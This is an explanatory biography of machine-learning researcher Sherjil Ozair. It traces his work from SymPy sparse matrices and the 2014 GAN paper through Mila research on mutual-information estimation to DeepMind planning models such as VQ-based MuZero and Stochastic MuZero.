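# Sherjil Ozair: career and research from Mila and the GAN paper to DeepMind and General Agents

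## From IIT Delhi to Montréal and the 2014 GAN paper

Sherjil Ozair is a machine-learning researcher and the founder of General Agents, a company that built software to operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. He co-wrote *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) with Ian Goodfellow, Jean Pouget-Abadie and five others. The paper introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN is a generative model, which means it learns the pattern of its training data well enough to produce new examples like them. It is trained by a contest between a network that makes samples and a network that tries to tell them from real data.

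In 2011 Ozair was studying computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT). By December 2013 he was writing papers with Yoshua Bengio at Université de Montréal, and the GAN paper came out in June 2014. He then did doctoral research at Mila, the Montréal AI institute that Bengio founded. After that he went to Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, briefly to Tesla, and then to General Agents. Prometheus, the AI company led by Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj, reportedly acquired General Agents in 2025.

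The order of those jobs comes from Happenstance's *Sherjil Ozair*, an automatically compiled profile without dates, so his publications are a better guide to the timing. Mila's alumni page, *Sherjil Ozair*, includes conference papers from 2018 and 2019. csauthors' bibliography, *Sherjil Ozair*, lists at least 22 papers from between 2014 and 2024, including papers on planning and game-playing from 2022 and 2023.

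### Student work and the move to Montréal

Ozair's first documented project was writing sparse matrix code for SymPy, a Python library that does algebra with symbols as well as numbers. He worked on it in the summer of 2011 through Google Summer of Code, a programme in which Google pays students to work on open-source software, and described the work in *GSoC 2011 Report Sherjil Ozair* (Ozair, 2013). A sparse matrix is mostly zeros, so a program can save time and memory by storing only the other entries. He wrote two storage schemes because a lookup table of entries was quick to build and read but awkward for Gaussian elimination, which works row by row and ran much better on a list of rows. The hardest part was merging the new code with SymPy's existing matrices, which he had not finished when he wrote the report. SymPy is among the pinned projects on Ozair's GitHub page, which is decent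 evidence that the student and the later researcher are the same person.

In the report he called his university "the Indian Institute of Technology" without naming the campus. Goodfellow and colleagues describe him in a footnote to the GAN paper as visiting Université de Montréal from IIT Delhi. Neither document gives the title of his degree or the year he finished it.

Ozair's visit started well before the GAN paper. He was first author, under a Montréal address, of a paper from December 2013, at least five months before anyone had thought of GANs. The visit probably also continued past June 2014. Between the first version of the GAN paper and the published one, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the footnote about another visitor, Jean Pouget-Abadie of École Polytechnique, from the present tense to the past, but left Ozair's in the present.

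### Generative models before GANs

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Data pass through layers of simple units to produce a prediction. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total. To train the network, researchers measure the prediction's error, use calculus to work out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly (a step called backpropagation), and adjust every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The simplest layered design is called a multilayer perceptron.

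By 2013 such networks were very good at labelling pictures and sounds. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this discriminative learning and contrasts it with generative modelling, which aims to produce new examples that resemble the training data. Generative modelling lagged behind, largely because the probabilities a model gives to all possible images must add up to one, and there are too many images to compute that sum. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2 to the power of 784 possible black-and-white images.

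A common way to avoid computing the sum was to use a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. If the walk runs long enough over the space of images, the places it visits serve as samples. But plausible images sit in clumps separated by vast empty regions, and a walk can stay stuck in one clump for a very long time.

In *Multimodal Transitions for Generative Stochastic Networks*, Ozair, Yao and Bengio (2013) worked on the generative stochastic network (GSN), a method that Bengio and others had recently proposed. A GSN learns a single step of a random walk and leaves the overall distribution implicit. To train it, researchers add noise to a real example and teach the network to assign high probability to the clean original. To generate new examples, they repeatedly add noise and use the network to remove it.

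Earlier GSNs could only propose restorations clustered around one best guess. Ozair and his co-authors showed why that fails with data points that lie along a spiral. With enough noise, a point may land midway between two arms of the spiral and could have come from either. A single-peaked guess has to cover both arms and the gap between them, so the model generates points in the gap, where no data exist. Using less noise makes the walk take tiny steps and make little progress. They instead had the network set the parameters of a second model, a neural autoregressive density estimator (NADE), which predicts the variables one at a time, each given the ones before, and can represent several peaks at once.

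The fix plainly worked on the spiral, but results on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, were more mixed. Ozair and colleagues estimated how probable real digits were under each model, on a logarithmic scale where higher is better. With 150,000 samples, their model scored −114, better than the −121 of an ordinary single-peaked GSN. But a single-peaked GSN scored −106 when trained with "walkback", an existing technique that lets the walk wander off and trains the model to bring it back.

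### The origin of the GAN

Goodfellow and colleagues presented GANs as an extension of the GSN idea that did away with the Markov chain. Goodfellow has described how he came up with them, most recently in a 2025 interview with Peter Bauman, *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*. He had the idea at a going-away party in Montréal for him and another student, Razvan Pascanu, on or about 26 May 2014. Some fellow students wanted to train an image generator by checking its output against statistics of real photographs, starting with average brightness, then correlations between pairs of pixels, then products of three pixels at a time. They asked him how to program the three-pixel products. He told them these would never fit in memory (a thousand pixels give about 166 million distinct triplets) and suggested that a second neural network learn which features to check.

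They objected that training one network was hard enough without training a second one inside the same loop. Goodfellow went home and tried it anyway. He reused code from an earlier paper on classification for both networks, and within about an hour his first run had produced recognisable handwritten digits. The next day, about two weeks before the deadline for NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, he emailed the lab to ask who wanted to write a paper with him.

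This is one man's recollection eleven years later, but it fits the paper's acknowledgments, in which Goodfellow and colleagues thank Les Trois Brasseurs, a brewpub, "for stimulating our creativity".

Ozair is listed sixth of the paper's eight authors, after Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie, Mehdi Mirza, Bing Xu and David Warde-Farley, and before Aaron Courville and Bengio. His own contribution is not on record, and the paper has no statement of who did what. Goodfellow told Bauman that all his co-authors made important contributions, but he did not say what each of them did, and he did not name the students at the party or the people who answered his email.

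### How the two networks train each other

The first network, the generator G, turns a list of random numbers z into a sample G(z), such as an image. Different random numbers produce a different image. The second network, the discriminator D, takes an image x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with each side improving because the other does.

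Both networks work on a single score:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real images x in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. The first term is high when D gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is high when D gives generated images a probability near 0. Training adjusts D to maximise V and G to minimise it, which is why this is called a minimax game.

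In each round of training, D's weights move a small step in the direction that raises V, calculated from a batch of real examples and a batch of generated ones. G's weights then move a small step in the direction that lowers V, calculated from new random inputs. Training D to perfection before each change to G would take far too much computation, and with a finite dataset D would memorise the data. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one step of each, and *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same alternation. G never receives a real example. Its only information about the data is the gradient that comes back through D, meaning the direction in which a small change to the image would make D rate it more real.

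Early in training, G's fakes are so bad that D rejects them with near certainty. This makes log(1 − D(G(z))) almost flat, so G gets almost no signal. The fix was to have G maximise log D(G(z)) instead. Suppose D converts a raw score into a probability with a sigmoid function, and gives a fake a 1% chance of being real. With respect to that score, the slope of the original objective is 0.01 in size and that of the replacement is 0.99, about a hundred times as steep. The game's equilibrium stays the same.

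### The best discriminator and the value −log 4

Write p_data(x) for how often x turns up in the real data and p_g(x) for how often the generator makes it. Hold the generator fixed and look at one particular x. Its contribution to V is

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

To find the best D(x), set the derivative to zero: p_data(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

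which is the share of all the x's in circulation that are genuine, if real and generated samples circulate in equal numbers.

In a toy world with two possible images, A and B, the real data are 80% A and 20% B, and the generator currently produces 40% A and 60% B. Then D*(A) = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67 and D*(B) = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. An A is probably real and a B is probably fake, so the generator can lower V by making more A's. With natural logarithms, V under this discriminator is about −1.21.

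When the generator matches the data exactly, producing 80% A and 20% B, the formula gives D* = 1/2 for both images, so the best discriminator can do no better than chance. Both averages in V become log(1/2), and they add up to −log 4, or about −1.39.

No generator can push the value lower than that. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, against the best discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions. This divergence measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. In the toy example it was about 0.086, and doubling it gives the gap between −1.21 and −1.39.

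A second proof in the paper shows that the generated distribution, p_g, converges on the real one if D reaches its best response at every step and p_g can be adjusted directly, in small moves. Real training meets neither condition, because it updates D one step at a time and adjusts the weights of a network instead of p_g itself. The network can produce only some distributions, and training may get stuck before it converges. In the June version, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that using a multilayer perceptron introduces "multiple critical points". In the published version they were blunter, writing "so the proofs do not apply", and they justified using such networks by how well they perform in practice.

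### Experiments and limits

They trained GANs on three sets of small images: MNIST, the Toronto Face Database, and CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of objects and animals. The results were difficult to score because a GAN produces samples without computing a probability for a given image. As a workaround, they used a Parzen window, placing a small bell curve on each generated sample and adding the curves up into a rough probability distribution. They then checked how probable real images from a held-out test set were under that distribution. A higher probability meant a better score.

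| Model | MNIST | Toronto Face Database |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial nets | 225 ± 2 | 2057 ± 26 |
| Deep GSN | 214 ± 1.1 | 1890 ± 29 |
| Deep belief network | 138 ± 2 | 1909 ± 66 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 ± 1.6 | 2110 ± 50 |

The GAN ranked first on digits and second on faces, where the margins of error for the top two models overlap. For CIFAR-10, the paper showed samples but gave no score. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the Parzen estimate used for the scores is noisy and works poorly on high-dimensional data such as images, so the scores deserve limited trust. They printed randomly chosen samples beside the nearest training images to show that the network had not simply memorised its training data, and claimed only that the samples were "at least competitive" with those of the better existing models.

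They also described the method's weaknesses. If G is trained for too long without updating D, it may turn almost every random input into one of a few outputs that fool D. They called this "the Helvetica scenario"; it is now usually called mode collapse. The method also couldn't handle discrete data such as text, because G learns from small changes to its output and a letter can't be changed slightly. Its advantages were that sampling took a single pass through the network, with no random walk, and that the images could be sharp, whereas chain-based methods needed some blur to move between clumps.

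Ozair kept working on generative models with Bengio that autumn. Their paper *Deep Directed Generative Autoencoders* (2014) builds on the autoencoder, a network with an encoder that turns an input into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the code. An autoencoder becomes a generative model if one can also draw new codes and decode them. "Directed" means that sampling runs one way, from code to data, so this design, like the GAN, does not need the random walk of the 2013 paper.

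### Later standing

GANs caught on slowly. Goodfellow told Bauman that they drew modest interest at once, that strong follow-up work took about a year to appear, and that they took off in November 2015 with DCGAN, a version by Alec Radford and others. GANs then stayed popular for at least five years, far longer than he had expected.

In 2024 the GAN paper won a NeurIPS Test of Time award, which honours work from the conference ten years earlier. Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, listed Ozair among its eight authors and reported more than 85,000 citations. They made an exception that year by honouring two papers. The other, on sequence-to-sequence learning by Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, had about 27,000 citations.

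By then GANs were no longer the leading way to generate images. Goodfellow largely attributes this to the problem his friends had raised at the party, that it is hard to train one network inside the training of another. He says later methods avoided this complication, though adversarial training is still a component of many image generators. At the same conference that gave the award, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* that GANs don't deserve their reputation for being difficult to train. They derived a better-behaved training objective to deal with mode collapse and failure to converge, replacing the ad hoc tricks that had accumulated.

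## Doctoral research at Mila on learning representations

Ozair published nothing new with the Montréal group for more than three years after *Deep Directed Generative Autoencoders*. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists two new papers by him from that period, both dated 2015. He wrote one, on generating probabilistic programs automatically, with Aditya Nori and two others. The other described Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu, and had more than thirty authors, including Dario Amodei and Andrew Ng. His next paper, in January 2018, listed a Mila address, as did four more by June 2019.

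It is unclear when Ozair began his doctorate or whether he finished it. Happenstance calls it a PhD and lists Aaron Courville and Yoshua Bengio among his "collaborators and advisors", without separating the two roles. Mila lists him as an alumnus but gives no degree, and dblp has no thesis under his name. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Yoshua Bengio* page doesn't include him among Bengio's doctoral students either, but its list has only ten names and stops at 2018, when Ozair was still publishing from Mila. Bengio is the most likely supervisor, since he co-wrote all five of the Mila papers and Courville co-wrote only two.

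In a March 2019 paper, Ozair listed his affiliations as Mila and Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, and thanked the Google Brain team for its "productive and empowering research environment". He appears to have been an intern there, though the paper doesn't say so.

All five Mila papers make use of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable tells you about another.

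### Estimating mutual information with a neural network

Suppose someone cuts a pile of photographs in half. Left and right halves of the same photograph are matched pairs, and the distribution they come from is called the joint distribution. Shuffling the right halves gives pairs from the product distribution, in which the two sides have nothing to do with each other. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

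I(X; Z) = E_joint[log( p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z)) )]

The fraction compares how often a pair occurs among matched halves with how often it would occur by chance. If shuffling makes no difference, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. Unlike correlation, mutual information also detects relationships that don't follow a straight line.

Counting is enough to find the fraction when the variables have only a handful of possible values, but it doesn't work for photographs, because almost no pair appears twice. Older methods sorted the data into bins or measured distances between neighbouring points, and they worked poorly on data with many dimensions.

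Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, got around this with a formula that Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan had published in 1983. Ozair was the fourth of the paper's seven authors. Take any function T that gives each pair a score. Then

I(X; Z) ≥ E_joint[T] − log E_product[exp T]

The right-hand side can be computed from averages over matched and shuffled pairs, without knowing any probabilities. The gap between the two sides is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative, and it is zero when T equals the logarithm of the unknown fraction plus any constant.

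For example, suppose X is a fair coin toss and Z is a copy of it, so their true mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. Let T be a when the two agree and 0 when they differ. Matched pairs always agree and shuffled pairs agree half the time, so the bound is a − log((exp a + 1)/2). The bound is 0 when a = 0, 0.38 when a = 1, and 0.64 when a = 3, and it approaches 0.69 from below as a grows.

In the method, called MINE, T is a neural network. Each training step takes a batch of matched pairs, shuffles one side to get unmatched pairs, computes the bound, and adjusts the network's weights to raise it. The final value of the bound is the estimate. Taking the logarithm of an average over a small batch makes the gradient slightly wrong, and Belghazi and colleagues reduced this error by keeping a running average over many batches. The set-up resembles a GAN's discriminator, but an opposing network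 is optional.

They first tested MINE on correlated, normally distributed variables, for which the true mutual information is known. Both MINE and an older nearest-neighbour method were practically exact for one-dimensional variables, but MINE was clearly closer for twenty-dimensional ones.

They then used MINE to reduce mode collapse, the tendency of a GAN to produce only a few kinds of output. The generator got an extra reward for high mutual information between its images and part of its random input. If many different inputs lead to the same image, the image carries little information about the input, so the reward is low. The test data were stacks of three handwritten digits, with 1,000 possible combinations. DCGAN produced 99 of them, and the version with MINE produced all 1,000. PacGAN, which shows the discriminator several samples at once, also produced all 1,000, so MINE matched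 the best existing method on this test but did not clearly beat it.

Mutual information can also be reduced, as in the "information bottleneck", where a classifier learns a description of the input that keeps what it needs to predict the label and discards the rest. On MNIST digits with the pixels in scrambled order, MINE brought the error rate to 1.01%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The nearest competitor reached 1.06% once it had the same kind of added noise, a difference of five digits on a test set of 10,000.

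### Replacing the random walk

*Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models* (Kumar, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) returned to the problem that motivated Ozair's 2013 paper, random walks that get stuck. An energy-based model assigns every image a number called its energy, which is low for plausible images. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images to which the model assigns low energy. Finding those low-energy images normally requires a random walk of this kind.

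They trained a generator network to supply the images instead. A generator that looked only for low energy would keep producing the same few images, so it also had to keep its output varied, or in technical terms to maximise its entropy. Entropy is hard to measure directly. But a generator's output depends only on its random input, and in that case the entropy of the output equals the mutual information between the two. An estimator like MINE could therefore do the job. (They used a close relative that worked better in practice.)

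On stacks of four digits, the model produced all 10,000 combinations, compared with 9,538 for WGAN-GP, a strong GAN of the time. On colour photographs, the generator alone did somewhat worse than WGAN-GP on both standard measures of image quality. Adding a short random walk over the generator's inputs, where the clumps lie closer together, raised its Inception score above WGAN-GP's (7.31 against 6.81), but its Fréchet distance was still worse (33.18 against 30.95, where lower is better).

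### The exponential sample problem

By this time many researchers were using mutual information for representation learning, which means training a network to turn raw data into a compact description useful for other tasks. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC), a leading method, trains the network to match an item, such as a video frame, with its true partner, such as a later frame, in a batch of otherwise random ones. Improving at this task raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the item and its partner.

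Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, argued that learning representations by maximizing mutual information can't work well when the mutual information is large. One co-author, Aäron van den Oord of DeepMind, was also an inventor of CPC. Their argument adapts a 2018 theorem by David McAllester and Karl Stratos. Under that theorem, a lower bound on KL divergence that is computed from n samples and reliable for any data distribution will almost never exceed log n. Mutual information is a KL divergence, so confirming a mutual information of I takes about exp(I) samples.

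This is roughly because shuffled pairs match by luck with a probability of about exp(−I). With far fewer than exp(I) samples, there will probably be no lucky matches, so the data can't be used to tell whether the probability of one is one in a million or one in a trillion.

Their test data show how fast the requirement grows. Each image held several handwritten characters, each from a different alphabet, and its partner held the next letter of each alphabet. The number of samples needed is the product of the alphabet sizes:

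| Characters per image | Mutual information (nats) | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 55 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 55 × 52 = 2,860 |
| 3 | 11.8 | 2,860 × 48 = 137,280 |
| 9 | 34.4 | about 900 trillion |

With 50,000 training pairs, the most information anyone can confirm is log 50,000, or 10.8 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The theorem thus predicts trouble between two characters and three, and CPC's descriptions were indeed nearly perfect for one and two characters and much worse for three.

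In practice, the network stops learning early. Recognising two or three of the nine characters is enough to pick the right partner from a batch, so training does little to make the network encode the rest.

Ozair and colleagues proposed measuring the difference between matched and shuffled pairs by the Wasserstein distance instead of the KL divergence. If each distribution is a heap of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, counting both how much sand moves and how far. KL divergence ignores how far. It can be huge when two sets of images differ only in a single telltale pixel. The new measure also has a form that a network can maximise:

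I_W(x; y) = max over f of ( E_joint[f] − E_product[f] )

where f must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input does. A network under that rule can't inflate one small difference into a large score. To score higher it has to take in more of the differences.

In practice they kept CPC's objective and added a penalty, borrowed from work on GANs, that pushes the network towards satisfying the rule. They called the result Wasserstein predictive coding (WPC) and tested whether a simple linear classifier could recover the hidden facts, such as which characters were present, from the learned descriptions. WPC did better than CPC on the character images over a range of training-set sizes, and its accuracy fell more gradually as characters were added. It also reached its best performance with batches of only 32, whereas CPC kept improving with larger ones.

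WPC's accuracy still fell as the number of characters grew, whereas an ideal method would have been unaffected. Ozair and colleagues attributed this to enforcing the rule only approximately. Its advantage over CPC also shrank when they used convolutional networks, the standard design for images, on characters laid out in a grid. On photographs of faces cut into left and right halves, WPC scored 0.87 with either kind of network, and CPC scored 0.85 and 0.82. Most of the evidence came from data built to have high mutual information, so it is more convincing about the problem with CPC than about WPC as a solution.

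Ozair also worked on the theory of these estimators in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, written with Ben Poole, van den Oord and two others. Kumar and colleagues credit the paper with bringing the various estimators into a single framework.

### Reading the state of Atari games

Another way around the limit is to replace one large mutual information with many small ones. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) did this for video games and cited the Wasserstein paper as part of the reason. Ozair, Ankesh Anand and Evan Racah were equal first authors, and R Devon Hjelm, a co-author of MINE, was the last author.

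Their method, Spatiotemporal DeepInfomax (ST-DIM), trains a network on pairs of consecutive frames. It divides the screen into patches, each drawing on about a sixteenth of the picture. The network must use its description of a whole frame to identify each patch of the next frame among patches from unrelated frames. It must also use its description of each patch to identify the patch in the same place one frame later. Because the network has to match every patch separately, it can't succeed by recognising only one conspicuous thing on the screen.

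Checking what such a network has learned requires knowing what is happening in the game. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, where the programmers stored the ball's position, the score and the number of lives. The team used annotated copies of the games' code to find which byte held what. They labelled 308 variables across 22 games and released a tool that attaches the labels to every frame.

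For the test, they trained a network on unlabelled frames, froze it, and trained a linear classifier to predict each variable from the network's 256-number description of a frame. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over all the games. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms.

| Method | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest value | 0.14 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 |
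| Untrained network with random weights | 0.44 |
| Predicting the next frame's pixels | 0.58 |
| CPC | 0.61 |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 |
| Network trained on the labels | 0.82 |

The variational autoencoder, a generative version of the autoencoder, did worse than an untrained network. Anand and colleagues suggest that the untrained network did well because its convolutional design already suits images. They attribute part of ST-DIM's lead over the generative models to small objects, on which ST-DIM scored 0.51 and the autoencoder 0.18. A ball covers so few pixels that a model trained to rebuild the whole screen can leave it out with almost no increase in error.

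Boxing shows the early-stopping problem in a real game, because the on-screen clock alone is enough to match a frame with its successor. CPC scored 0.79 on the clock but 0.04 on the opponent's vertical position, while ST-DIM scored 0.92 and 0.38. Pixel prediction did worse than ST-DIM on the clock, at 0.27, but better on the opponent's position, at 0.42. Pixel prediction also beat ST-DIM in River Raid.

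The benchmark measures whether facts about the game are easy to read from a description. Anand and colleagues expected such descriptions to help with prediction and control, but they didn't train an agent to use them to play.

### Learning to act without a reward

Ozair's remaining Mila paper did involve an agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward, so it has little to learn from when rewards are rare. One solution, called "empowerment", has the agent maximize its influence on its surroundings, measured as the mutual information between its actions and their effects.

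*The Journey is the Reward* (Binas, Ozair and Bengio, 2019) turned this into a signalling game. The agent receives a random code word and acts. A second part of the same system observes what happens and predicts the word, and a correct prediction earns a reward of 1. To succeed, the agent has to find actions with reliable and distinguishable effects. Most earlier versions predicted the word from the final state only. This one had a memory and used the whole sequence, so two routes to the same end point could represent different words.

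The test world was a 9-by-9 grid with three movable blocks. The agent could push each of the 81 pixels in one of four directions or leave it alone. A block moved only if enough of the pushes on it went in the same direction, so random pushing usually did nothing. With 256 possible words, the trained agent needed a median of 9 steps to communicate a word, compared with 179 for a baseline that effectively guessed. With 16 words, the figures were 3 and 11. The workshop paper tested only this small artificial world, and Binas and colleagues left harder tasks for later.

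Ozair moved on to planning with learned models at DeepMind. Van den Oord and Anand both co-wrote papers with him again in 2021. Other researchers kept using ST-DIM and MINE. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (2023) extends ST-DIM to games where part of the screen is hidden. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses MINE in training robots to copy recorded human actions.

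## DeepMind research on planning and world models, and the move to Tesla

Ozair's first paper from DeepMind, *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021), came out in June 2021, two years after the last of his Mila papers. A footnote lists him at both DeepMind in London and Mila, so he may still have been working on his doctorate. His start date and job titles at DeepMind are unclear. According to Happenstance, he spent several years there on planning, reinforcement learning and world models, learned models that predict how an environment changes, often in response to actions.

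He and Yazhe Li were equal first authors of the 2021 paper. He was third of five authors on its successor, Stochastic MuZero. He was also one of at least 25 authors on each of three other papers, which introduced the game-playing system DeepNash, Google's Gemini models and the world model Genie.

### Why a deterministic model fails

Ozair and Li wanted to extend MuZero, a DeepMind program introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Its predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead with a perfect simulator, which gave the exact position after any move. MuZero learns its own model of the game, so it can also plan where no simulator exists. The model predicts only what planning requires: the reward, the probability of each move, and the position's value (how well the game is likely to end). It doesn't reconstruct the board or the screen.

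Both programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one branch at a time. At each position s, the search follows the move a with the highest

Q(s, a) + P(a|s) U(s, a)

Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the network's initial probability for it, and U is a bonus that shrinks each time the search tries the move. With the settings in the 2021 paper, after 100 visits to a position, an untried move with a P of 10% gets a bonus of about 1.26, while a move with a P of 50% that the search has tried 49 times gets about 0.13. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search uses that estimate to update the averages along the path.

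MuZero's model predicts a single future for each sequence of actions. That works in chess if the sequence includes both players' moves, but it fails when something the program can't observe affects what happens next.

Suppose an opponent has two equally likely replies. Moving the knight wins after the first reply and loses after the second, while moving the bishop does the opposite. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the position is worth 1, because a player who sees the reply before moving can always win. A model that blends the two replies into one future gives both moves, and therefore the position, a value of 0.

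### Turning observations into codes

To represent several futures, Ozair and Li used the vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which two of their co-authors, Aäron van den Oord and Oriol Vinyals, had helped introduce in 2017. A VQ-VAE has a codebook, a finite list of vectors. The model replaces the encoder's output with the nearest codebook entry before passing it to the decoder, so each code is just the number of an entry in the list.

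Replacing z with its nearest neighbour leaves no useful gradient, so during training the error signal skips that step and passes straight to the encoder. The training objective also keeps the encoder's output close to the codebook:

loss = reconstruction error + β‖z − e‖²

where β sets the weight of the second term.

In the planning model, the encoder takes the past states and actions together with the next state, and outputs a code. The decoder reconstructs the next state from the same past and the code. Since the decoder already has the past and the program's own action, the code needs to contain only what those don't determine, which in chess is roughly the opponent's reply.

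The chess model combined one entry from each of two codebooks. Ozair and colleagues give the size of each codebook as 128 in the main text and 64 in the appendix, which would make 16,384 or 4,096 combinations. Bigger codebooks can represent more outcomes but make the search take more computation.

In a second stage of training, another network learns to predict a sequence that alternates between actions and codes, along with rewards and values. It can then look ahead without rebuilding the board at every step, which would make a large search too slow.

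### Searching over actions and codes

The search tree alternates in the same way. At one kind of node the program chooses an action, as in MuZero, and at the other it chooses the environment's response, picking the code k with the highest

Q̂(s, k) + P(k|s) U(s, k)

Q̂ depends on what the designers assume about the environment. If they treat it as neutral, Q̂ is zero, and the search visits codes roughly in proportion to the probabilities the network assigns them. If two codes have probabilities of 70% and 30%, for example, ten visits split seven to three. Ozair and colleagues found that this worked better than drawing codes at random, because the proportions in small random samples often differ from the intended ones.

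Q̂ is Q if the environment is cooperative and −Q if it is an opponent, which steers the search towards the replies that are worst for the program. If 90% of human chess players answer a move with a blunder and 10% find the reply that refutes it, a neutral search values the move at about 0.8. An adversarial search concentrates on the refutation, so its estimate moves towards −1.

### Results in chess

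Ozair and colleagues trained their programs on about 3.5 million recorded games between people, with no self-play. They compared ordinary chess, where MuZero could model both players' moves, with "single-player chess", where a program saw only its own moves and the positions it faced, so the opponent's replies became part of the environment.

Each program played 100 games as white and 100 as black against Stockfish 10, a conventional chess engine, at skill levels from 0 to 20. MuZero did far worse in single-player chess than in ordinary chess, and more search made it worse still, because the search relied on a model that mishandled the missing replies. The VQ program, restricted to the same single-player view, was as strong as two-player MuZero, and the two had similar win rates when they played each other.

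The VQ programs had an extra stage of training, so Ozair and colleagues checked whether more computation would help MuZero catch up. Training it three times as long slightly improved the two-player version but not the single-player version, which won less often at every Stockfish level when given 1,200 search rounds per move.

This is good evidence that the missing replies caused the failure, rather than a lack of training. The claim that the VQ program matched two-player MuZero is less precise. Ozair and colleagues call the two "on par" but show the win rates only in charts, without printed percentages. Over 200 games, a 50% win rate also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

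The best results also relied on a search setting that treated the environment as hostile. With the neutral setting, the program was weaker and did not seem to benefit from more search. Ozair and colleagues think this is because the model had learned from its training data to predict the replies of people of widely varying ability, who played differently from Stockfish.

They also tried a version called VQPure, which used codes for the program's own later actions as well as the opponent's, and it too matched two-player MuZero. Such codes could help when there are millions of possible actions, because the number of codes need not grow with the number of actions. They left for future work a design called VQJumpy, in which one code could cover several time steps.

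### Predicting a 3D maze

The second test used DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment. An agent searched a maze for apples and teleported to a random location whenever it found one. Ozair and colleagues collected about 101 million episodes of 128 steps each while this agent was learning, so the data included both clumsy and skilled play.

These images needed much richer codes than a chessboard did. One VQ-VAE compressed each frame, and a second described the changes over time with 32 codes per step, each from its own codebook of 512 entries. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, then learned to predict the sequence.

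To test the model, they showed it the first 16 frames of an episode, generated 1,000 possible continuations, and measured how far the closest one was from what happened. A good model of an uncertain world should get close at least once. A deterministic network did much worse than every model that could represent several futures, because it predicted the average of all possible outcomes.

The comparison with autoencoders that used continuous descriptions was closer. Those autoencoders could be tuned for sharp images or for accurate long-range prediction, but favoring one meant losing some of the other. The VQ model was competitive on both. This experiment tested only prediction, so the evidence that the method improves planning comes from chess.

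### Stochastic MuZero

Julian Schrittwieser, the first author of the MuZero paper, helped Ozair and Li with their MuZero comparisons, and David Silver, who had led much of DeepMind's work on Go, discussed the project with them. Both then co-wrote the follow-up with Ozair, Ioannis Antonoglou and Thomas Hubert. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero. Antonoglou had also co-written the 2021 paper, which makes him Ozair's most consistent collaborator on planning.

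The new program splits each step in two. An action first leads to an "afterstate", the situation after the program has acted but before the chance event. In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved but before the opponent rolls the dice. A chance outcome then leads to the next state. Schrittwieser's blog post about the paper (2022) explains that the search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the program selects actions as MuZero does, and chance nodes, where it draws outcomes according to their predicted probabilities.

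The 2021 method already alternated between actions and codes, but it trained the codes first and the planning model second. Ozair and Li had named joint training as a promising next step, and Stochastic MuZero trains the two together. An encoder assigns a code to what happened next, while the rest of the model learns to predict that code from the afterstate. The codes are simply labels from a fixed codebook, in which each entry is a list of zeros with a single 1.

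The team tested the program on three games:

- In 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together and a new tile appears at random after each move, it averaged about 510,000 points, according to *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022). The rounded scores in HyperAI's *2048 On 2048* are 500,000 for Stochastic MuZero, 300,000 for ordinary MuZero, and 500,000 for AlphaZero with a perfect simulator.
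- In backgammon, it beat the Grandmaster setting of GNU Backgammon, a strong conventional program, with a much smaller search. GNU Backgammon examined several million positions per move on average.
- In Go, which has no chance element, it played as well as ordinary MuZero.

The clearest evidence for the method comes from the game 2048, where the learned model closed the whole gap between MuZero and a program that had the real rules. Schrittwieser says its score beat those of earlier programs, but *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* rates it as comparable to other learning methods.

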